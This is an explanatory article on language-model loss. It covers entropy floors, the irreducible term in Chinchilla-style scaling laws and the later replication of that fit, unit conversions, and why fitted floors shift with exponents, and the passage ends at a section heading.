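# Irreducible loss and human-level loss: estimating them from language model scaling fits

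## What a language model's loss measures, and four quantities called its floor

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Developers train the model on text that people have written, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that did come next. The loss is a single score that measures how well the probabilities match the text, and lower is better.

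Loss falls along curves regular enough to extrapolate as developers build larger models and train them on more text. The curves also flatten. Training cannot bring the loss to zero, because the start of a sentence rarely determines the rest, so researchers have tried to estimate where the decline would end. If a particular loss marked human-level performance, forecasters could also use the curves to estimate how much training computation a developer needs to reach it. Both estimates depend on what "floor" means, and people have used the word for at least four different quantities.

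### Cross-entropy loss

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.9 to four successive tokens in a text. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39, 3.00 and 0.11. The average, about 1.30 nats per token, is the cross-entropy loss on this text. More than half of the total comes from the token with probability 0.05. A confident wrong forecast raises the average a great deal, and assigning zero probability to a token that appears would make it infinite.

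Base-2 logarithms give the same quantity in bits, here 1.87 per token. A compression program can turn the model's probabilities into a code that stores a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, which is why Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, call the average a code length.

Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss in nats. In the example, the perplexity is e^1.30, or about 3.7, so the model did as well as if it had spread its probability evenly over 3.7 options each time. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the same result looks much larger as a perplexity. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports that the language model Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, which is a loss of 1.97 nats per token.

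### Why entropy is a floor

Take one position in a text. Given everything before it, human writers go on with word w with probability p(w), and the model assigns that word probability q(w). Averaged over what writers do, the loss at this position is the sum over all words of p(w) log 1/q(w). Since log 1/q equals log 1/p plus log p/q, the sum splits:

Σ p log 1/q = Σ p log 1/p + Σ p log p/q

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source. It contains no q, so it doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the writers' probabilities to the model's, which is the extra loss caused by q differing from p. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. The average of ln(q/p) under p is therefore at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero because the q's sum to no more than one. The KL divergence is minus the average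 of ln(q/p). It is zero only when q equals p everywhere, and the loss then equals the entropy.

For example, if writers continue a certain sentence with "tea" three times in four and with "coffee" once in four, the entropy is 0.56 nats. A model that gives each word probability 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, of which 0.13 is KL divergence. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 correctly favors it, but by too much, and has an expected loss of 0.65. Only a model that assigns exactly 0.75 and 0.25 reaches 0.56, and no model can do better, because the writers themselves vary. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even an omniscient predictor has a minimum loss above zero.

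The floor depends on the information available to the predictor. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses it as the entropy of the output given the input, and attributes this remaining entropy to relevant information missing from the input, such as a writer's mood or a fact in a document that the model does not have. Supplying more of that information lowers the floor. A longer preceding text can also lower it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relies on the fact that conditioning on more of the preceding text never raises the entropy.

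The identity is exact, but a measured loss doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is KL divergence. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give the example of a classic sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives each group a probability of 1/2 has a loss of log 2 on the answer, all of it KL divergence. At the "tea or coffee" position, a loss of similar size would be mostly entropy. The two positions look alike in the corpus, because each long context occurs about once, with a single continuation. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the KL part from the corpus alone, so the entropy of the text has to come from another source. Researchers have estimated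 it from fitted curves, from people's guesses at letters, and from compression.

### The scaling law and its constant

The curve that forecasters most often use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, α and β are positive constants. A and B scale the two fractions, and the exponents α and β set how fast each fraction shrinks as N or D grows. E is what remains as both fractions approach zero, so it is called the irreducible term. The reducible loss is L minus E.

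The three terms come from comparing three predictors. The first is the best possible predictor of the text, of any kind, and its loss is E. The second is the best predictor that a transformer (the standard neural network design for language) with N parameters could represent, and its loss is higher than E by A/N^α. The third is the transformer of that size produced by training on D tokens. Its loss is higher than the second's by B/D^β, because the data are finite and training stops after a finite number of steps.

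With the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. E makes up 87% of that loss, while the parameter term contributes 0.08 and the data term 0.16. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten lowers the total by only 6%, to 1.81, but it halves the reducible loss, the part above E, from 0.25 to 0.12. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's mistakes of understanding track the reducible loss, so small changes in the total can go with large changes in what the model can do. Because the reducible loss is so small, anyone who measures progress by distance from the floor needs to know E to within a few hundredths of a nat.

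Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This assumes that a transformer given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computation, would model the distribution of the data exactly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) state this assumption in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. If it is false, E also includes the KL divergence that remains in the limit. They fitted the same kind of curve, a constant plus a power law, and found usable constants for images and video. For language, they wrote that even the largest models of the day did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

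### Converting the units

A loss in nats per token depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, happens to cut. Longer tokens are fewer and each is harder to predict. Older estimates of the entropy of English are in bits per character, and the conversion takes two divisions:

bits per character = nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × characters per token)

Dividing 1.69 nats by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives 2.44 bits per token. At four characters per token that is 0.61 bits per character, and at three it is 0.81. The second division can therefore move the answer by a third, and the right divisor varies with both text and tokenizer. Scheibner and colleagues measured it for four models on nine collections of English:

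| Characters per token | Where the figure comes from | 1.69 nats per token, in bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | round number | 0.81 |
| 3.59 | poetry, the lowest value in Scheibner and colleagues | 0.68 |
| 4 | round number | 0.61 |
| 4.79 | filtered web text, their highest value | 0.51 |

Small vocabularies push the figure lower still. *Parameter Golf* (2026), about a contest to train very small models, reports roughly 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. (In plain English text a byte is nearly always one character, so bits per byte and bits per character come to almost the same.)

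One participant in an online discussion of Chinchilla appears to have confused bits with nats. The participant recalled a figure of 0.7 for ideal prediction of text, assumed about three characters per token, and multiplied to get 2.1, which seemed consistent with Chinchilla's loss of just under 2. The 0.7 appears to be in bits per character, because the same comment compares it with losses in bits per byte. The product is then 2.1 bits per token, or 1.46 nats, while Chinchilla's loss is in nats. The fitted floor of 1.69 nats is therefore higher than what was meant as a generous upper bound on the ideal loss. Three characters per token was also too low. A later comment put the figure at about 4.3, which converts 0.7 bits per character to 2.09 nats per token, so the two errors nearly cancel and the original 2.1 was about right.

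Per-token figures can be misleading even within one experiment. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of building a tokenizer. The new method lowers perplexity on test text by 12%, but bits per character by only 0.9%. Most of the apparent gain came from cutting the text into slightly shorter tokens.

Bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, though many researchers treat it as if it were. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider untrained models that spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. They find that two published tokenizers, both with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, which is more than the entire 0.61 computed above. This dependence matters less for a floor. Schaeffer and Koyejo also note that under bits per byte only the true distribution gets the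 best score, and that identical predictions get identical scores however the text is split into tokens. The entropy of a text in bits per byte is therefore a property of the text, but a fitted E converted to the same unit may still depend partly on the tokenizer used.

### Four numbers under one name

The *entropy rate* of a text source is the lowest average loss per symbol that any predictor could reach with unlimited preceding text. It can be lower than every measured loss because real models see a limited window. It differs between sources, so "the entropy of English" depends on the corpus. For example, Scheibner and colleagues found clearly longer codes for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia. Whether the rate is above zero is an open question.

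The *irreducible term E* is the constant in the fitted scaling formula, and it can differ from the entropy rate. It is extrapolated from models that share one design, context window, training method and mixture of text, and a limited window or an imperfect design pushes it above the entropy rate. The fit also assumes a shape for the curve, and part of any error in that shape ends up in E, which can make E too high or too low.

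*Human predictive loss is* the loss a person gets when assigning probabilities to the next token of text someone else wrote. It is higher than the entropy whenever the person's probabilities differ from the true ones, and they differ a lot. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people were consistently worse than the small models GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B in both perplexity and how often their top guess was right.

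Writing human text is a different task from predicting it, so people's ability to write it doesn't show that they can predict it with a loss as low as its entropy. Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, imagines someone making up nonsense words. Whatever the speaker says is a human output, but a predictor has to have put probability on that exact word beforehand. In ordinary prose, suppose novelists name a minor character by picking among eight names about equally often. A novelist only has to pick one, but a predictor's average loss can't be lower than about 2.08 nats (ln 8). A reader who puts half of the probability on a favourite name and spreads the rest evenly averages 2.40 nats, even if that reader is also a novelist.

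The *indistinguishability target* is a loss close enough to the entropy that a judge needs a long sample to tell the model's text from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, want a model's behaviour to be broadly indistinguishable from a human's to a trained expert over a long horizon. How far the target lies above the entropy depends on the sample length and the judge's skill, which somebody has to choose. Barnett had earlier equated E with roughly human-level performance. In his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he notes that reaching human level would then take infinite computation, and moves the target to some small distance above E.

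Human predictive loss and the indistinguishability target are both called "human-level loss", but current models have passed only the first. GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, already predicted tokens better than people did. The indistinguishability target requires that an expert judge be unable to tell a thousand tokens of the model's own writing from human writing, which comparing token predictions doesn't test.

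## How the irreducible term is fitted, and the values obtained

The irreducible term E is the only one of the four quantities estimated directly from training runs. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the losses, and fit a curve that includes E as a constant. An influential early study fitted its curves without this constant.

### Scaling laws before Chinchilla

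Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257, and the models read windows of 1,024 tokens. On logarithmic axes the losses fell along straight lines, so they fitted pure power laws. For a model with N parameters (leaving out those that store the vocabulary) and ample data, the formula is

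L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Similar formulas describe how the loss falls with more training tokens (exponent 0.095) and with more compute (exponent 0.050). In all of them, the loss approaches zero as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues expected real losses to level off above zero, because natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

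"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" guesses at a floor from the point where two of its fitted curves cross. Its rule for spending compute puts most of any increase into larger models, so the amount of training text grows only as compute to the power of roughly 0.26. The compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. The curves cross at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. The paper conjectures that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. It also warns that small changes in the exponents could shift the numbers by an order of magnitude. With the paper's rounded constants, the crossing is nearer 10⁵ petaflop-days and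 1.5 nats per token.

The conjecture depends on training text growing slowly with compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found that it should grow about as fast as model size, or roughly as the square root of compute. Under that rule, the loss given by the data formula falls as compute to the power 0.048, almost the same as the compute formula's 0.050. The curves are then nearly parallel, so the point where they cross means little. The 1.7 is probably close to the later 1.69 only by coincidence, since the two figures also come from different text and tokenizers.

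Henighan and colleagues added a constant later in 2020. They fitted it twice for most kinds of data, once against model size and once against compute. If the constant is a property of the data, the two values should agree. The values for raw images did, at 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for 8×8 pixels and 2.20 and 2.21 for 32×32. The values for video were 1.01 and 0.95. For mathematics problems they were 0.28 and 0.14, a discrepancy the researchers thought might come from a training setting called weight decay.

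For language, they list a power law with no constant. A constant was easier to find for images. At 8×8 pixels, their formula puts a billion-parameter model within 0.02 nats per token of the irreducible loss, so the data already include the flat part of the curve. The language losses, which came from GPT-3 and smaller versions of it, were still falling steadily at the largest size.

### Chinchilla's fitting procedure

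*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses three methods to find the best balance between model size and training text. Only the third produces a value for E.

The method starts from the final losses of more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. In some runs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size for four different lengths of time. In others, they fixed the compute at one of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and divided it between size and data in many proportions. This variety is necessary because if size and data always rose together, it would be impossible to tell how much each one reduced the loss.

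Each run also followed a schedule that lowered the learning rate (the size of the training updates) over the run's own length. A model stopped partway through a longer schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that Kaplan and colleagues misjudged how much data to use because they relied on losses from unfinished schedules.

Next they rewrote the scaling formula in logarithms. With a = log A, b = log B and e = log E, the predicted log loss is

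log L(N, D) = log[ exp(a − α log N) + exp(b − β log D) + exp(e) ]

The right-hand side is the log-sum-exp function, whose three exponentials are the parameter term, the data term and E. This form keeps A, B and E positive whatever values the search tries for a, b and e. It also lets the search work with numbers of similar size, whereas A and B can differ from E by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

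The fit then has to score how far each prediction lies from the observed loss. Let r be the predicted log loss minus the observed log loss. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the sum over runs of the Huber loss:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

The Huber loss grows with the square of errors below the threshold δ and linearly with errors above it. With δ = 0.001, the threshold is an error of about 0.1%, or 0.002 nats on a loss of 2. Under ordinary least squares, a run the formula misses by 5% would count 2,500 times as much as one it misses by 0.1%. Under the Huber loss it counts about 99 times as much, so a few odd runs affect the fitted curve less.

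Values of δ above 0.001 made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs badly, while smaller values made no difference. Even at 0.001, the runs below about 10²¹ operations fit worse than the rest, and the Huber loss in effect treats them as outliers. The value of E therefore depends mainly on the larger runs, whose losses are also closest to it.

To find the minimum, they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill step by step and uses recent slopes to estimate how the surface curves. Because it can get stuck in a local minimum, a dip that isn't the lowest one, they ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The starting points were all the combinations of five values of α, five of β, five of e, six of a and six of b. The starting values of E ran from 0.37 to 2.72.

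They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the formula 100 times to random samples of 80% of the data. They published the results only for two exponents derived from α and β, and gave no error for E. The best model size grows as compute raised to one of these exponents, β/(α + β), whose 80% interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455.

The paper's own results already suggested a problem, because the recommended amount of training data for a model of 67 billion parameters is about 1.5 trillion tokens under the first method and 4.1 trillion under the third.

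### The replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the third method. They took the data from a chart in the original paper that shows each run as a dot. The dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. Compute is about 6ND, so the number of training tokens D can be calculated from the compute and the model size N. They converted the chart to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour as text, then matched the colours against the chart's scale. Because the scale has 256 colours, they could read each loss only to within about 0.01.

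This gave them 245 runs. Five had very high losses, up to 70% above those of other models with similar compute. They also had the least training text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of the main fit and followed the original procedure on the other 240, with the same Huber threshold and starting points. To estimate standard errors, they refitted the formula to 4,000 samples of 240 runs, each drawn at random with replacement.

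| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs (standard error) | The same with the five outliers, 245 runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

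The new E is about four standard errors above the old one. E and β differ significantly from the original values, while A, B and α do not. B has a very large standard error, but the data still determine the whole data term fairly well because changes in B and β can offset each other. At 30 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 divides the term by about 1.6, and raising B by 60% cancels the change. The last column is more worrying for anyone who needs E, because five of the 245 runs moved it by 0.07 nats.

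The two main fits predict similar losses for actual models. For Chinchilla, the unrounded original fit predicts 1.92 nats per token and the refit predicts 1.97, a difference of under 3%. But the reducible part of the loss is 0.23 nats in the original and 0.16 in the refit, almost a third less. Any estimate of the compute needed to approach the irreducible loss depends on this reducible part.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons why the published formula fits the data badly. One is that the paper rounds β to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large. Restoring the missing digits removes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of fit) between the published formula and the refit.

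The rest of the gap comes from an optimizer that stopped too early. This kind of optimizer stops when further steps improve the objective by less than a set tolerance. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, which made the objective hundreds of times smaller. The improvements therefore fell below the tolerance before the parameters reached their best values. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

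Early stopping also explains the narrow intervals. In each round of the bootstrap, the optimizer stopped close to where it started, so every round gave almost the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide for the exponent β/(α + β), roughly 50 times wider than the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would need 2,500 times as many runs as they used, or 600,000 (about 510,000 if the width isn't rounded up to 0.05). Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

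Besiroglu and colleagues support their refit by noting that it implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. This agrees with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas the original estimates imply about 70. The agreement is good evidence for the new exponents but weaker evidence for the new floor, E, because adding a constant to every loss does not change which model is best for a given compute budget. It supports the new E only indirectly, because the fit determines E together with β.

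The replication also contained an error. In Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blogger extracted the dots directly from the original PDF and got model sizes that differed from the replication's by about 10%, although the compute values matched to five decimal places. The chart has no tick marks on its size axis, so Besiroglu and colleagues had worked out the scale from the positions of the text labels, adding an estimate of half the character height. The resulting positions were not consistent with a logarithmic axis. The blogger first took a dashed line on the chart to mark 40 billion parameters, but after an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil used a second panel to place it at 39.6 billion.

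Correcting the sizes hardly changes the irreducible term. A single refit still gives E = 1.82, and the bootstrap gives 1.80 with a standard error of 0.03. The corrected bootstrap values of the other parameters are A = 370 (148), B = 2,399 (1,152), α = 0.33 (0.02) and β = 0.37 (0.02), all within one standard error of the replication's. Neither extraction recovered all the original runs, so the refits could differ from a fit to the full data.

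Many people had used the original values by the time of the replication. Besiroglu and colleagues list work on the cost of running models, the carbon footprint of training and whether developers would run out of text. They also list an estimate from their own organization, Epoch AI, of the maximum compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

Researchers still use the procedure. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same Huber loss and optimizer to diffusion models, which generate text differently from the models described so far. Others have replaced L-BFGS with a least-squares routine from SciPy, a standard software library. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares the two on a new set of runs and finds that L-BFGS does slightly better.

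The larger difference in that comparison is between the runs used for fitting and larger runs held out for testing, which used up to 1,024 times as much compute. With L-BFGS, the average Huber loss is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs and at least 9 × 10⁻⁵ on the held-out ones. If most errors exceed the threshold of 0.001, these figures correspond to average errors of roughly 1% and 9%. On a loss of 2 nats, 9% is 0.18 nats, which is more than the difference between the original Chinchilla estimate of E and the refitted one. A formula can therefore fit its own runs closely and still predict much larger runs poorly, and estimating E requires extrapolating further still, to infinite model size and data.

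### Other published floors

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of the reducible loss shows up as disagreement within groups of separately trained models, which requires a value for the loss floor E.

Some of the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues study are small ones they trained themselves, with at most 170 million parameters. These models read text one byte at a time, in windows of 512 bytes, or about 85 words. To estimate the loss floor for them, the researchers measured the losses of publicly released models under the same context limit and extrapolated, which gave 0.593 bits per byte. The lowest loss they measured was 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base, which Moonshot AI released in 2025. The estimated floor is 7% below that.

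They use a separate floor of 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334) for web pages collected in August 2026. They chose recent pages to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. A model that has memorized a passage can score a loss below the entropy of the source, so its loss on that passage can't be used to estimate the floor. This problem is more likely to affect the 512-byte estimate, because its text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages public since 2024, and Kimi-K2-Base may have trained on some of the passages. If it did, both 0.638 and the floor extrapolated from such losses could be too low.

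The table lists these values beside the earlier ones. For the Chinchilla runs, the third column assumes between 3.59 and 4.79 characters per token, the range that Scheibner and colleagues measured for other tokenizers. For WebText2, Kaplan and colleagues report 4.3 characters per token.

| Source | Published value | Bits per character or byte | Text | Tokenizer and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
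| Kaplan and colleagues, crossing of two trends | about 1.7 nats per token | 0.57 | WebText2 | 50,257-token vocabulary; 1,024 tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fit | 1.69 nats per token | 0.51 to 0.68 | MassiveText: web pages, books, news, code | SentencePiece tokenizer |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 1.82 nats per token | 0.55 to 0.73 | the same runs | the same |
| Shape of Code, corrected bootstrap | 1.80 nats per token | 0.54 to 0.72 | the same runs | the same |
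| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, extrapolation | 0.593 bits per byte | 0.593 | FineWeb-Edu | scored per byte; 512 bytes |
| Kimi-K2-Base, measured loss in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.638 bits per byte | 0.638 | FineWeb-Edu | scored per byte; 512 bytes |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, recent web pages | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260 to 0.334) | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) | Common Crawl, August 2026 | each model's own tokenizer, scored per byte; up to 1,024 tokens |

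Only a few of these rows can be compared directly. The three based on the Chinchilla runs share their text, tokenizer and models, so they differ only because of how the chart was read and how the fitting was done. The extrapolated 0.593 and the measured 0.638 can also be compared with each other. Kaplan and colleagues' 1.7 is in nats per token, like the Chinchilla values, but the tokens are different.

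The two floors from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can both be expressed in bits, but they come from different text and different context lengths. On the recent pages, a window of 1,024 tokens holds about 4,800 bytes, more than nine times the 512 bytes used in the FineWeb-Edu measurements. A longer context should lower the floor, and the floor for the recent pages is lower, but we can't tell from these two numbers how much of the difference comes from the context and how much from the text.

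Loss varies widely with the kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on 19 collections, and its loss ranged from 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub to 1.111 on mathematics problems. Its loss on code is lower than every floor in the table, even though Chinchilla is far from a perfect predictor. A floor fitted to one mixture of text is therefore not a lower limit on the loss for another.

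When a fit is impossible or unreliable, researchers sometimes replace E with the lowest loss that any model has reached. Measured on enough unseen text, this loss is an upper limit on the floor for that context length. It is also easy to use, because once E is fixed, a power law in L − E becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes and can be fitted with a simple regression. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the lowest loss as the upper end of their range of values for E and repeat their fits across the range.

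Using the best model's loss as E treats that model as perfect. Every other model then appears closer to the irreducible loss than it is, and the reducible loss appears to fall more steeply with size than it does. For the byte-level models, raising E from 0.593 to 0.638 raises the exponent on model size only from 0.187 to 0.199, because the losses of these small models are far above either value. The choice of E matters more for a model whose loss is close to it. The largest Delphi model, with 9.7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the recent web pages. Its reducible loss is 0.113 if E is at the top of its range, 0.129 at the central value and 0.186 at the bottom.

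## Why the fitted floor moves

The Chinchilla refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a higher floor than the original fit, 1.82 nats per token against 1.69, and also a larger data exponent. These changes go together because, at the scales researchers can afford to test, a high floor with a large exponent gives almost the same losses as a lower floor with a smaller exponent. The training runs therefore determine the combination of floor and exponent fairly well but leave each value uncertain on its own.

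### Two curves that agree until the data end

Take two formulas for the loss in nats per token, where x is training compute in multiples of the smallest run:

Curve 1: L = 1.80 + 1.20 x^−0.18

Curve 2: L = 1.70 + 1.287 x^−0.155

Suppose a laboratory has runs from x = 1 to x = 1,000. (The nine fixed budgets in the Chinchilla experiments covered a factor of 500.) The differences below come from unrounded losses.

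| Compute x | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.987 | +0.013 |
| 10 | 2.593 | 2.601 | −0.008 |
| 100 | 2.324 | 2.330 | −0.007 |
| 1,000 | 2.146 | 2.141 | +0.005 |
| 10⁶ | 1.900 | 1.851 | +0.049 |
| 10⁹ | 1.829 | 1.752 | +0.077 |
| no limit | 1.800 | 1.700 | +0.100 |

Within the range the laboratory tested, the curves never differ by more than 0.013 nats, which is about the error in each loss that Besiroglu and colleagues read from the Chinchilla chart. Data from hundreds of runs could still be enough to distinguish the curves if the errors were random and one of the two formulas were exactly right, but in practice the errors aren't random and neither formula is exactly right.

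The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know when the loss will reach a target:

| Target loss | Compute on curve 1 | Compute on curve 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 1.7 |
| 1.90 | 9.9 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 6 |
| 1.85 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 44 |
| 1.81 | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 × 10⁶ | 46,000 |
| 1.75 | never | 1.3 × 10⁹ | – |

The exponents in this example are realistic. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) estimates how fast the reducible loss falls with compute when the compute is divided optimally between model size and training text. Fitting the usual formula to the Chinchilla runs gave an exponent of 0.178, and fitting a small neural network to the losses from the same runs gave 0.16.

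The reason for the trade-off is that the floor depends on the curvature of the loss, which is hard to measure. Let s be the rate at which the loss falls per unit of ln x, and let κ be the rate at which s itself shrinks. For a constant plus a power law with exponent γ, s = γ(L − E) and κ = γ²(L − E), so

E = L − s²/κ

Near x = 32, the middle of the range, the two curves have losses of 2.44 and 2.45 and slopes of 0.116 and 0.117. Their curvatures differ more, at 0.021 and 0.018. A laboratory that underestimates the curvature by 13% will put the floor 0.1 nats too low, even if it measures the loss and slope almost exactly.

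The same calculation works with three runs whose compute rises by the same factor each time. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, gives the formula for error rates, and the algebra is the same for losses L₁, L₂ and L₃:

E = L₂ − (L₁ − L₂)(L₂ − L₃) / [(L₁ − L₂) − (L₂ − L₃)]

The denominator is the first drop in loss minus the second. Well before the curve visibly levels off, the two drops are nearly equal, so the denominator is small and a slight error in one loss changes E a lot. The next table uses three exact losses from curve 1, whose floor is 1.80, and shifts only the middle one by 0.01.

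| Range of compute covered | E if the middle loss is 0.01 too low | E if it is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.81 | 1.79 |

A real fit uses many more than three runs, so random errors partly cancel, but an error shared by all the mid-sized runs remains.

### Repeated fits

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much the fitted floor varies from sampling alone. They trained small transformers on educational web pages, choosing the learning rate, batch size and other training settings at random for each run. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to several separate samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but spread apart beyond them, and the estimated floors varied widely. They conclude that estimates of the floor are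 unreliable until the loss begins to saturate, which it has not done at these sizes.

The problem also affected a practical comparison in the same paper. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original design put them after each block of computation (post-norm), and most later models put them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took about three years to settle on pre-norm, and Lourie and colleagues wanted to know whether small experiments would have been enough to choose between the two. They trained 128 pre-norm models at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). For post-norm, which is harder to tune, they trained 511, 512 and 128 models at those sizes.

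Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling laws in two ways, once with a separate floor for each design and once with a single floor for both. When fitted to the two smaller model sizes, both versions predicted the largest about equally well, so this test could not show which was right. For larger models, pre-norm stays ahead if the floor is shared, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if the floors are separate, at a scale beyond any they tested. They therefore preferred pre-norm for other reasons, because it had lower losses near the data and good settings were easier to find.

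A shared floor makes sense if E is the entropy of the text, because both designs model the same text, but it makes less sense if each design has its own limit.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) give numbers for a similar comparison between a transformer, a network of recurrent layers (which carry a fixed-size memory forward through the text), and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, with five amounts of text per size. They averaged the loss over 11 collections of held-out text. They first fitted all five parameters of the Chinchilla formula freely, then fixed both exponents at 0.22, roughly the average of the free estimates.

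| Design | E with free exponents (95% interval) | E with exponents fixed at 0.22 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) |
| Recurrent only | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) | 1.61 (1.59 to 1.62) |

Fixing the exponents reverses the ranking, moving the transformer from the highest floor to the lowest. The paper's text gives slightly different fixed-exponent values for the first two designs, 1.569 and 1.597, in the same order. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's apparently lower floor in the free fit was an artifact of the fitting.

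Both floors moved in the direction the trade-off implies. Fixing the exponents raised the recurrent network's parameter exponent from 0.18 to 0.22, and its floor rose by 0.15. The transformer's exponent dropped from 0.25 to 0.22, and its floor fell by 0.10. The quality of the fit hardly changed. The transformer's R², the share of the variation in loss that the formula accounts for, went from 0.9976 to 0.9975. The narrow intervals in the last column are therefore easy to misread, since they show the uncertainty in E only if both exponents are known to be 0.22.

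### How far the data can narrow the floor

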